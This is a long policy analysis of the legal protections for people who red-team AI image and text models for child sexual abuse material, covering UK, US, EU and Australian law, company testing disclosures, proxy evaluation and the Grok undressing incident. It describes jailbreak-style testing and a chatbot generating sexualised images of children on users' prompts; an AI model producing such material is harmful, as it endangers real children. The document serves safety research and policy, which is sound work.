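The defence began as a short addition to the ban on child abuse image generators. In the version of the Crime and Policing Bill that reached the House of Lords, clause 63 created that offence, and subsections (5) to (8) allowed regulations to authorise testing to investigate such generators. The Secretary of State or a person named in the regulations could carry out the testing. The power expressly covered related acts, including "the retention of information".

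On 12 November 2025 the government tabled replacement clauses, which became sections 111 and 112. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that they extended the defence to testing for other forms of child sexual abuse content, such as advice on grooming techniques, and for extreme pornography and NCII. The Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice wanted the defence too, so it became UK-wide.

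The change also shifted control from Parliament to ministers. Under clause 63, an outside tester's name had to appear in regulations, whereas section 111 lets ministers authorise testers administratively. The Home Office argued that the list of testers would change over time and that delays could leave nobody able to test new tools. That is a reasonable argument for speed, but Parliament will now approve the general rules without necessarily knowing which companies will use them. The change also removed the express reference to keeping information, which is one reason the legal position on retained images is unclear.

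### Should developers have to test?

Child-safety groups welcomed the defence. The IWF supported a change that would let bodies like itself test AI tools thoroughly (*AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules*, 2025). Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, also welcomed it but argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

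Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* records the same argument in the Lords, where a peer speaking for Amendment 209 described the government's measure as "permission, not obligation". The amendment would have made risk assessment compulsory and required companies to mitigate the risks within 14 days. It would also have held companies outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, to the same standard through the National Crime Agency. The peer cited a study across 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children said that someone had manipulated their images into sexually explicit ones in the past year. That figure is strong evidence of harm, but it does not measure how much of the harm compulsory assessment would prevent.

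Existing regulation may not fill the gap. During the debate on the defence, Baroness Doocey cited the view of Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, that chatbots do not trigger the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content because the law does not treat them as having intent. In March 2026 the government proposed a power to bring chatbots under the Act later. Baroness Kidron objected that the power was left to the minister's discretion and did not define a chatbot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

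Ministers presented the defence as removing an obstacle to testing. Lord Hanson told the Lords that it could help a company to understand its models, find weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs". Section 111 became law without a duty to test. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that later, in December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. He was discussing advanced models in general, so this is only indirect evidence of the government's view on child-safety tests.

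The disagreement depends largely on why companies don't test now. If the law is what stops them, permission should be enough, and the engineers at Thorn who hold back for legal reasons fit that explanation. But permission won't make a company test if it would rather not know what its model can produce. Testing costs money, the scheme may charge fees, and a bad result gives the company a problem to fix. Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, went too far when she said that the measure would mean legitimate AI tools "cannot be manipulated into creating vile material". Voluntary testing cannot guarantee that, particularly for a model whose developer never applies to take part.

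Compulsory testing would create practical problems. Parliament could hardly order companies to generate CSAM before a defence is available, and requiring every developer to do so would spread illegal images and distressing work across many more offices. An American developer could not comply in the United States without breaking federal law. A compulsory risk assessment would avoid most of these problems because a company could base it on training data, safeguards and lawful substitute tests. For higher-risk models, the law could require a test by an authorised outside body. The case for some duty seems strong, but that does not mean every company should generate the images itself.

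Reynolds's worry about access also seems weaker here than for frontier testing in general. Most countries ban CSAM, so a foreign company would have some difficulty explaining why it had left the British market to avoid checking for it. A duty would do less about models that people have already downloaded. The IWF and other child-protection organisations have continued to press for stronger rules. Their joint recommendations in *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026) include regulating chatbots, making all aspects of products safe by design and keeping unsafe products off the market.

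### What still has to happen

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* page. Section 255 of the Act brought sections 111 and 112 into force on 29 June. This gave effect to ministers' power to make regulations, so official copies of the Act show the testing provisions as "in force" although no tester can rely on them.

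In November 2026 Mai and colleagues wrote that the defence had commenced but was not yet operational. Three of the four work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, so they are well placed to know. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published draft regulations, opened a consultation or named any authorised testers. Before the defence can work, ministers must draft the regulations, consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on devolved matters, win approval from both Houses of Parliament and then authorise someone. The Act sets no deadline and does not require ministers to make the regulations.

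According to the government's May 2026 factsheet, models specialised for CSAM were not yet illegal in the UK, although the images they produce are. If ministers bring the ban on those models into force before the testing regulations, researchers who now study the model files without running them would need to rely on the crime-prevention defence or stop.

### A charity tests an image model

Suppose a British charity hears that a new image generator can produce CSAM. Without authorisation, the charity cannot prompt the generator for illegal images to check. It can still ask the developer about the training data and safeguards, run lawful substitute tests and, if it is a reporting hotline, assess images that the public reports.

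The IWF has already run into this limit with chatbots. Over two months in 2025, its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM from one website that offers chatbot characters. They later found chatbot pages showing images of known victims, but the IWF could not test whether the chatbots themselves generated CSAM because this was "beyond our current legal remit". The answer would affect the remedy, because the website can remove uploaded images and block the uploaders, but if the model generates the images, new ones can appear after every removal.

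Suppose that the regulations exist and the charity has an authorisation. Its conditions, invented for this example, require an offline computer, two named analysts and deletion within 30 days. The analysts send the model 1,000 requests and get 12 illegal images, a failure rate of 1.2 per cent. One analyst makes and stores the images and shows them to the other for a second opinion. Each act would normally be an offence, but the defence could cover all three. The developer then adds a filter, the charity repeats the test, and the model produces only one illegal image.

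The charity can give the developer the failure rates and describe which kinds of request led to failures. It probably could not hand over the 12 images unless the developer was authorised too, because otherwise the developer's staff would possess CSAM without a defence. Without the images, the developer would have to improve its filter from a description, unlike the company in the logo example. If the developer is American, a British authorisation would not protect its staff under US law, even if the charity were allowed to send the images.

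## What protection for testers exists or is proposed outside Britain?

At least one American state, Arkansas, exempts some AI safety tests from its CSAM laws, but no federal exemption exists. EU law allows national defences, and Australia has a defence for approved research that might cover some tests. Several better-known American protections for researchers deal with other legal risks.

### Protections that do not reach CSAM

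Outside researchers who test a company's model risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. After reading an early draft, OpenAI widened its existing safe harbour to include academic research on model safety.

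A company that gives up its right to sue testers still cannot stop a prosecutor from charging them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that knowingly asking a model for some content can be illegal even during red-teaming. They recommend that governments create safe harbours, where appropriate, to protect people who test models for illegal content, and they think guaranteeing such protection may require legislation.

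In the United States, researchers sought a narrower protection, an exemption for testing AI from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The section prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the US Copyright Office, refused the exemption on 28 October 2024, partly for lack of evidence that the section deterred such research, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

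The Office's reasoning helps researchers despite the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council took part in the proceeding, reports that the Office does not consider it a breach of section 1201 to use jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) or to open a new account after a ban. But this settles only whether the testing method breaks copyright law, and an illegal picture is still illegal when a tester obtains it through a jailbreak.

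The Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research comes closer, because it concerns criminal charges. It directs federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The research must aim to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and researchers must try to avoid harming anyone.

The policy does not mention the CSAM statutes, which create separate crimes. Even if prosecutors wanted to apply it by analogy, it might not fit this kind of testing, because a model that makes abusive pictures on request may have no security flaw in the usual sense. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says existing protections for security research may not cover problems such as synthetic intimate imagery.

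### What the states exempt

The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) extended the state's CSAM offences to AI images that an ordinary person would take for pictures of a real child, but exempted images generated in "adversarial testing" done in good faith to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems producing such material. The governor signed the bill on 22 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse*.

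The exemption applies to two offences, which together cover making, possessing, viewing and distributing the images. It is broader than the federal defence for someone who promptly destroys one or two pictures, because that defence does not cover making them. The exemption also covers photographs altered with AI, and it does not exclude those that show a real child.

The Act is less clear about who can use the exemption. It protects an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law for businesses that give many users access to a server. A company that offers an image generator online should qualify, and a court would probably extend the protection to employees who run its tests. A university researcher working on her own computer might not qualify. The Act also defines adversarial testing as work in a controlled environment "in collaboration with" an AI developer, so a charity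 would have difficulty using the exemption to test a model if the developer objected.

The Act excludes anyone who tests for "personal or exploitative purposes", but it does not require testers to register, keep records or delete the results. Disputes about a tester's purpose would probably arise only after the police had found the images.

Other states have extended their offences without clearly protecting testers. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026) counts 46 states that had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2026. Mithani writes that "some states" exempt adversarial testing but names only Arkansas.

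In Texas, a company is not liable under the state's AI Act if it discovers a violation through its own red-teaming and corrects it, according to Recording Law's *Texas AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* reports that the Act bans developing or distributing AI systems with the sole intent of producing CSAM. The defence applies only to the Act, which the state attorney general enforces, so a tester charged with possessing an illegal image under Texas criminal law would need a different defence.

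Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 32* (2026) creates an offence of developing or distributing an AI system designed for CSAM, and exempts genuine university activities. The Act adds no such exemption to a separate provision that makes it a crime to generate CSAM with AI "for any purpose", with a minimum sentence of five years. A Wyoming professor might therefore lawfully build such a system for research but commit a crime by using it to generate CSAM.

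### Why a state exemption does not stop a federal charge

The Arkansas exemption protects testers only from prosecution under state law. It cannot change the federal CSAM statutes, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme when the two conflict. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), for example, the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban home-grown cannabis even for patients whose use was legal in California. A tester who complied fully with the Arkansas exemption could still face a federal charge for producing an obscene image.

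President Trump's executive order of December 2025 does not change this. It seeks to discourage state regulation of AI, but Stanford CIS reads it as directing federal agencies to leave state laws on AI-generated CSAM alone. States may therefore have more freedom to pass exemptions, but prosecutors would not have to apply them to federal charges.

A state exemption does not prevent federal prosecution, and a federal safe harbour that covered only federal crimes would leave testers exposed to prosecution in most states. To reliably protect a company with offices across the country, Congress would also have to override conflicting state offences, or the states would have to pass matching exemptions.

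### Proposals for federal protection

Pfefferkorn has made the most developed case for a federal safe harbour. She told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow law allowing AI companies to test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Her template for a short bill is the REPORT Act of 2024, which lengthened the time that companies must preserve reported material. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote.

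Pfefferkorn also considers measures that would not need Congress. The Justice Department could state in a public "comfort letter" that it will not prosecute responsible red-teaming, much as it did for security research in 2022. The president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could revoke it, as President Trump did with President Biden's AI orders within days of taking office. Individual companies could also make private agreements with the Justice Department, but she doubts this would work on a large scale. None of these measures would bind state prosecutors.

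Pfefferkorn (2026), in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, returned to the subject after users had xAI's chatbot Grok undress people in photographs. Her article called for a safe harbour and immediate congressional hearings, according to Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026). She pointed out that the Justice Department protected security researchers only after major Russian hacks, and argued that Congress should not wait as long this time.

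In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI recommends that US states create a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to detect and report abuse, preserve evidence, and conduct safety research and red-teaming. It also asks federal policymakers to protect people who test image models in good faith, with some involvement from the Justice Department. OpenAI does not explain whether the department would approve each test, supervise the work or only issue guidance.

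Two details in OpenAI's proposal could cause trouble for testers. The proposal would deny protection to "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct", but testers need a safe harbour because their conduct is currently unlawful. A statute would have to state which illegal acts become lawful. OpenAI also wants states to make clear that attempts to generate CSAM are crimes even when a model refuses, partly so that police can act against offenders who repeatedly test safeguards. Red-teamers also repeatedly test safeguards, so a state that adopted the attempt provision without the safe harbour would make their position worse.

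OpenAI would benefit from this protection, but others also support the wider plan. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah and the head of NCMEC welcomed the document in its foreword, though none of them specifically endorsed the safe harbour there.

### What Congress has before it

In the U.S. Congress, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* on 22 July 2025. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. It would not protect red-teaming. Senator Cornyn said many companies do not screen their data for harmful material because the datasets are so large.

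A developer that followed the framework would get limited protection from lawsuits over this work. The protection would cover only data that automated tools had collected for training, such as pictures copied from websites, and not images that a finished model produced in a test. The bill bars any "cause of action", which ordinarily means a civil claim, so it probably would not prevent a criminal charge, even for cleaning a dataset.

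The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee as of June 2026, according to LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. No other bill in Congress appears to offer testers a defence for generating CSAM.

BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* describes another bill in Congress, which would protect approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for police and prosecutors. A company would need a contract with the agency and would have to meet security requirements. The bill passed its first chamber in May 2026, which shows that Congress is willing to consider criminal immunity for handling this material. The bill doesn't cover red-teaming, but a law for testers could similarly protect approved organisations that carry out a limited task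 and store the material securely.

### The European Union and Australia

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise producing and possessing CSAM, including realistic images of children who do not exist. The offences apply only to acts committed "without right". According to the directive's introductory text, this wording lets countries provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. A national parliament could therefore protect authorised testers without a change in EU law. The directive does not require this, so a company with offices in Paris and Berlin would have to check French and German law separately.

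Member states may also choose not to punish someone who makes and keeps realistic images of imaginary children solely for private use. They may do this only if making the images involved no pornographic material showing real children and there is no risk of distribution. This exemption would help companies little, because their tests are hardly private use. It also raises the same difficulty as American law when a model may have learned from real abuse images.

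In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the 2011 directive. It would clarify how the law covers AI images and extend the law to manuals on how to abuse children. In June 2025 the European Parliament also supported criminalising AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse offences. Testers would risk committing more offences under these changes, so the scope of any national defence would matter more. The 2011 directive applies until the EU adopts a replacement and member states put it into national law.

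The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, some of which the EU's criminal laws restrict. This general duty does not authorise anyone to generate CSAM.

Australia has more specific protection. Section 474.24 of its federal Criminal Code provides a defence to the main online child abuse material offences for conduct that benefits the public, including scientific, medical or educational research that a minister has approved in writing. Another defence covers people who develop content-filtering technology in good faith under recognised industry codes or standards. A university studying how image models fail could apply for research approval. A company that wanted to test every new version of its product might find it harder to show that routine quality control counts as research. Australian states also have their own offences.

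### Comparing the terms

The proposals differ most in who could test and which acts would be protected. They leave many practical details open.

| Measure | Who qualifies | Acts covered | Storage and destruction | Supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arkansas exemption | Online services working with a developer | Making, possessing and viewing AI images in good-faith tests | No rules | No supervisor |
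| Pfefferkorn's federal proposal | Possibly only a company's employees and contractors | Red-teaming for CSAM | Left open | Left open |
| OpenAI's proposal | Companies acting in good faith | Red-teaming, research, detection and reporting | Allows evidence to be preserved, with no rule for test images | Some role for the Justice Department |
| PROACTIV bill | Developers and data collectors | Finding, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped training data | Removal under NIST's framework | NIST writes the framework |
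| Australian research defence | People doing approved research | Conduct that helps the research and does not go beyond the public benefit | Not set out in the defence | A minister approves the research |

All five leave testing voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act Model Bill One Pager* (2026) describes a model state law that would require chatbots to pass a test before release, run by an outside evaluator that the state chooses. The test would cover sexual exploitation, among other risks to children. A mandatory test is easier to justify for a chatbot's written answers than for an image generator, because the two main federal CSAM statutes cover only visual material.

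The rules on storage need the most work, because deleting files quickly makes a test harder to check, while keeping them indefinitely leaves the company with a collection of CSAM. A workable law could set a short time limit, require encrypted storage and a record of everyone who opened the files, and allow a hotline to compute a hash before deletion. British ministers could set such conditions under section 111, but Arkansas has no comparable system for approving testers.

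### Would offenders use it as cover?

Offenders might pose as safety workers to exploit the protection. Mithani reports that Pfefferkorn would address this by limiting immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. Someone with a private collection at home could not then escape prosecution just by calling it research.

That rule would also exclude many of the independent researchers whom Longpre and colleagues want to protect. They argue that companies should not be the only ones to decide who is acting in good faith, since a company can benefit from keeping critics out. They also favour rules based on researchers' conduct, which a court can check afterwards, rather than on who the researchers are.

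Judging testers' conduct afterwards makes sense when the worst likely result is an unfair account suspension. It is harder to defend for CSAM, because a false claim of research could protect someone who had already made thousands of images. Approval in advance seems safer, and a public body could grant it to charities and universities as well as companies. Approved testers could still abuse their access, so the law would also need to require logs and a second person able to inspect the work.

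### What if the material leaks?

A leak from safety testing could put new abuse images into circulation. Testing on an offline computer and deleting images promptly would reduce this risk but not remove it. The risk also grows with the number of organisations that hold the images, which is a good reason to authorise a few capable testers rather than every company that asks.

The written test records may be more dangerous than the images, because a list of requests that defeat a model's safeguards could help offenders make many more images. Deleting the images would not remove this risk, so a safe harbour should also protect the records and limit what testers may publish, at least until the developer has fixed the fault. A fix may never reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

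### What about children whose likeness appears?

A test image can harm a real child even if it is never shared outside the test. The child has not agreed to it and may later learn that it existed. This harm is hardest to avoid with editing tools, because the obvious test is to upload a child's photograph and ask for a sexual version. A parent's consent would not solve the ethical problem, and courts should not assume that it solves the legal one.

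A safe harbour could forbid testers to use photographs of real children. This would prevent the most direct harm, but a generator might still reproduce a recognisable face from its training data. Testers would have to treat such a result as a serious incident, stop that line of testing and restrict access to the image. The rule would also limit what they could learn about editing tools. That seems acceptable, since the test is meant to protect children from this kind of image.

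Supporters can reply that leaving a widely used generator untested may harm far more children. This is a good argument for allowing some tests with invented children, but a much weaker one for using a real child, unless testers can show that no other method would find the fault.

### Is the law just an excuse?

Some companies might not test properly even if the law allowed it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some in Congress see protection for red-teaming as a favour to large technology companies they think should be punished.

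The suspicion is reasonable, because a company can already do a lot without breaking the law. It can check its training data, respond quickly to complaints and refuse to edit photographs of children to show them in swimwear. It can also test whether an editing tool removes people's clothes, using consenting adult volunteers. A company that has done none of this cannot blame all its failures on the CSAM statutes.

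But the legal risk already holds back engineers at Thorn, a charity that builds child-protection tools and has little reason to invent an excuse. A safe harbour would help organisations like Thorn if its terms covered them. It would also make a company's refusal to test harder to defend, because the company could no longer cite a possible prison sentence.

Immunity should cover only the test itself. If a company finds that its model produces CSAM and releases it anyway, the release should not be protected. Congress could also require a company that uses the safe harbour to fix serious faults or keep the model off the market. This would answer much of the complaint that the safe harbour favours large companies, though it might discourage some of them from testing. A separate duty to assess the risk, like the one debated in the House of Lords, would reduce that problem.

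## How do companies and charities test within present law?

Companies in the United States test the outputs they can lawfully produce and infer from the results what else a model could generate. They may ask an image model for adult nudity or question a chatbot about grooming, but they cannot request CSAM itself. Some developers avoid this testing altogether.

### Who may do what in the United States

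Kale and colleagues set out what American law lets four groups do. In the table, "rarely" means the law generally forbids the activity but allows narrow exceptions.

| Activity | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
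| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row covers the decisive test for a generator. Only the police may run it, and they may lack the money or skill to do so. Even a well-funded police unit would need access to each model before release, and again whenever the developer changed it.

Stability AI, which develops image generators, reports that a British police unit tested one of its models before release and that the model produced no CSAM. A direct test like this is better evidence than an indirect one, but its strength depends on how many requests the police sent and how hard they tried to make the model produce CSAM. It also cannot cover add-ons that users create later.

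Charities must divide the work in a similar way. When one of Thorn's detectors performs badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM. David Rust-Smith, the Thorn engineer, told Mithani that relying on partners slows the work. A hotline can give outside engineers limited, secure access to real material to build a detector.

Kale and colleagues want policymakers to let vetted institutions evaluate models under secure conditions. Until then, a company has to design its tests around the bottom row of the table.

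### A lawful test from start to finish

*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) is guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child abuse. It gives principles rather than a fixed procedure, but a company could develop a procedure from them before releasing, for example, an image generator with a chatbot attached.

The company would first have lawyers and child-safety specialists decide which risks it can test directly and which need a lawful substitute. In the United States, testers could ask the chatbot for grooming advice, because the two main federal CSAM statutes cover only visual material. For the image generator, they might request adult nudity and use the results to judge the risk of CSAM, though that inference has its own problems. The lawyers would have to repeat the review for an office in London, where saving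 the chatbot's grooming advice could be an offence.

The company would then write down what testers may attempt. The guidance calls for clear objectives, documented methods and consistent criteria for judging outputs, but leaves the exact limits to each company. This company might forbid any image request that combines children with sexual content, and tell testers to stop if an innocent request starts to produce sexualised results. Without such rules, a tester who is good at finding faults could end up attempting a crime.

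The Tech Coalition warns that a lawful test may unexpectedly produce illegal material, and advises companies to settle their procedures and reporting routes before testing starts. It says little about how to handle the file itself. Under a cautious plan, the tester would stop at once, make no copies and alert a named colleague without forwarding the image. The company's lawyers should decide beforehand how it will meet its duties to report and preserve the image, because those duties are hard to reconcile with the federal defence for people who promptly destroy such an image.

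Testing can then begin, using both people and software. Expert testers are better at finding new kinds of failure, while automated tests can cover many more requests and give more useful failure rates. The guidance recommends testing in several languages and in multi-step conversations, because a model that refuses a single blunt request in English may respond differently in another language or over a longer conversation.

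The Tech Coalition says companies must report any illegal material they find to NCMEC or the relevant authority. It has created a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM, which lets a company explain that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. The template should help police prioritize such reports, but it does not give the company immunity.

According to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), the bill would allow a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000 if a platform knowingly left out of a report that an image was AI-generated, when that information was reasonably available. A company reporting images from its own test would always have that information.

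Finally, the company would record what it tested, how and why, what the results mean and what it changed in response. The record must include the number of attempts, because 500 harmful outputs, in the Tech Coalition's example, is a failure rate of 50 per cent in 1,000 attempts but 0.005 per cent in 10 million. The coalition adds that a rising count may only mean that testers have become better at finding faults. This is correct, but it also suits the coalition's members, and a company can answer any suspicion by publishing the number and type of attempts alongside the failures. It should also repeat the test whenever the model or product changes materially.

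### What companies say they do

In April 2024 Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, began collecting child-safety commitments from AI companies. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual report, covers eleven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of their models' ability to produce CSAM and other sexually exploitative material involving children, but only "within the bounds of law". Each company's lawyers must therefore decide how much testing the promise requires.

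The table summarises what seven developers reported for roughly the first year. Stability AI's figures come from its own transparency report, and the others come from Portnoff and Simpson. Thorn did not audit any of the figures.

| Company | Testing reported | Limits of the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Tested all its models, using its own child-safety experts and outside specialists | Its models did not produce images, video or audio |
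| Google | Developed over 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024 | No failure rate |
| Meta | Tested for child exploitation and content close to CSAM, as far as federal law allows | No count of tests or failures |
| Metaphysic | Ran two practice exercises but had no regular red-teaming | Planned to start in early 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Ran automated tests on text and multimodal models | Relied on another company for image generation |
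| OpenAI | Tested image, video, audio and text models | Few details of methods and no results |
| Stability AI | Tested all its models with requests for adult nudity and sexual activity, and found CSAM-related issues in none | Percentages count models, not outputs |

Readers cannot tell from these accounts which company is safest. Anthropic and Stability AI both report testing 100 per cent of their models, but Anthropic's models produced no pictures, while Stability AI tested image models with a substitute. Google reveals far more than the others about the scale of its work, but does not say how many of the 700,000 responses were failures.

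Meta says it is illegal to create or attempt to create CSAM, even to test a safety system. It also believes its testing is highly effective at finding weaknesses and protecting against CSAM. Outsiders have no good way to check this, and Meta itself cannot lawfully settle the question by trying to generate CSAM.

Thorn compared companies' reported actions with their promises only where the companies agreed to this. For stress testing, the report includes the comparison for Mistral and Metaphysic but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Thorn found no gap between Mistral's reported actions and its promises, although Mistral had named further red-teaming as a priority for 2025. A finding of no gap is a fairly weak assurance because it means only that a company's own account matched its commitment.

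The promise also does not cover much of what happens after a model is released. A platform that hosts other people's models correctly told Thorn that it had no models of its own to test, but its users can still download a model that nobody has checked. Thorn says in *Safety by Design* (2025), its summary of lessons from the first year, that hosting sites do not consistently evaluate models before accepting them. It also calls for more independent testing, with partnerships between companies and public bodies to keep that testing lawful.

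Smaller companies may be further behind. Tech Coalition's *Addressing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse* includes a short checklist that asks whether a company red-teams for child safety and has a clear procedure for harmful outputs. It reassures companies answering "no" that many others are still developing these practices.

### What companies told Stanford

For a 2025 study, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu at Stanford interviewed 52 people about AI-generated CSAM. One of their main findings, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, was that legal risk is "hindering CSAM red teaming efforts" at mainstream AI companies. Kale and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that some developers avoid this testing entirely.

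The interviews are good evidence that some companies hold back, but they cannot show how many. Most of the 52 people interviewed worked in charities, universities, police forces and other organisations. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) counts eight staff at online platforms, a group that included AI companies, and says the researchers could not secure an interview with any firm that sells red-teaming services. The interviews also ended in February 2025, so some of those companies may have changed their practices since.

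This finding is compatible with companies' promises to Thorn, because a company can commit to testing "within the bounds of law" and then decide that the law permits almost no useful testing. Mithani found that few companies discuss this work publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences. A company that says nothing may be testing carefully on legal advice or not testing at all.

The same interviews help to explain why companies had marked only a small share of the files that NCMEC's staff labelled as AI-generated. According to Techdirt, platforms told the Stanford researchers that they were generally confident they could detect AI-generated CSAM. But the researchers found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically trying to establish whether AI made it. The low share therefore reflects what companies check more than what they could detect.

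### What developers disclose

Developers usually describe a model and its safety tests in a public document called a model card or system card. Kale and colleagues chose 14 widely used image and video generators from popular rankings and checked their cards for evaluations concerning children, explicit sexual content and CSAM.

Nine of the generators had a card. Only the cards for OpenAI's two video models, Sora and Sora 2, covered all three subjects. The card for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, covered explicit content but not children or CSAM. The other six cards, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, covered none of the three. Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma had no public card.

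Kale and colleagues stress that a missing disclosure does not prove that a company did no testing. For example, Google told Thorn about hundreds of thousands of evaluated responses across text, images, video and audio, yet neither of its two model cards in the audit reported a child-safety evaluation. Someone deciding whether to use Veo 3.1 would not have learned about this testing from its model card.

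Some companies have since published more. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) writes for Runway that the company considers child safety from a model's development through to what its users generate, and that its approach closely aligns with Thorn's principles. In *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, the Tech Coalition asks developers to cover their policies, processes and outcomes. Both are useful, but a company-wide statement can't replace test results for a particular model, because the next version may behave differently.

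Developers could disclose much more about content that they can test directly. A company could ask an image model for 1,000 scenes of graphic violence, count the failures and publish the rate. It could do much the same for a chatbot's written sexual content about minors, with legal advice on obscenity. For CSAM images, a published score has to come from a substitute, which the developer should name alongside the score, as Stability AI does in its report. A reader who saw "CSAM: 0 per cent" without that explanation might think the developer had tried to produce CSAM.

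Kale and colleagues point out that fuller disclosure could help offenders find poorly protected models. They also note that a developer can admit to weak safeguards in a card and release the model anyway. Publishing failure rates while keeping the test prompts private would reduce the first problem, though offenders could still use high rates to identify weak models. The second problem needs a rule about release, because a better card would not prevent it.

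### Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Some of the images showed children. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reproduces a post from Grok's account about an image generated on 28 December of two girls in sexualised clothing. The post gave their estimated ages as 12 to 16.

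That post contained an apology and a claim that xAI was reviewing the failure. But Grok had generated it in response to a user's prompt, so it was not a company statement and is poor evidence of what xAI knew or intended. Reuters contacted xAI and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Musk reportedly responded to some of the images with laughing emojis.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. California's attorney general and the European Commission also began investigations that month. X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.

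In an article calling for a safe harbour, quoted by Pixel Envy, Pfefferkorn writes that companies like xAI "can and should do more" to prevent such material, including rigorous testing, but that fear of the law deters them. Both points can be true, but one explains this failure better than the other.

A lack of safeguards seems the better explanation. xAI could have tested Grok on photographs of consenting adults, or blocked such edits from the start without any testing. X announced its restriction within about three weeks of the image of the two girls, and did not need a change in the law to do so. xAI was also not among the 11 companies in Thorn's report, and its image generator was one of the five without a public card.

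The legal limits matter more for what xAI can learn now. It can test the new restriction with adult volunteers, but it cannot lawfully ask Grok for explicit images of children to see whether a determined user could still get them.

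## How much can a harmless substitute reveal?

Proxy evaluation means testing a model on lawful, less harmful content and inferring how it would behave on forbidden content. A proxy test can show that a safeguard is weak, but it is much worse at showing that a model is safe, because the tester never sees the model attempt the forbidden task.

### What testers use as substitutes

Someone testing an image generator for CSAM can choose between four kinds of proxy test, each of which depends on a different assumption.

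| Test | Example | What the tester has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each component alone | Request ordinary pictures of children and, separately, adult nudity | A model that can show both can also combine them |
| A harmless pair | Request a child wearing glasses | The model combines the harmless pair about as easily as the forbidden one |
| Refusal or blocking | Check whether a filter stops a request before the generator runs | Offenders write similar requests and cannot remove the filter |
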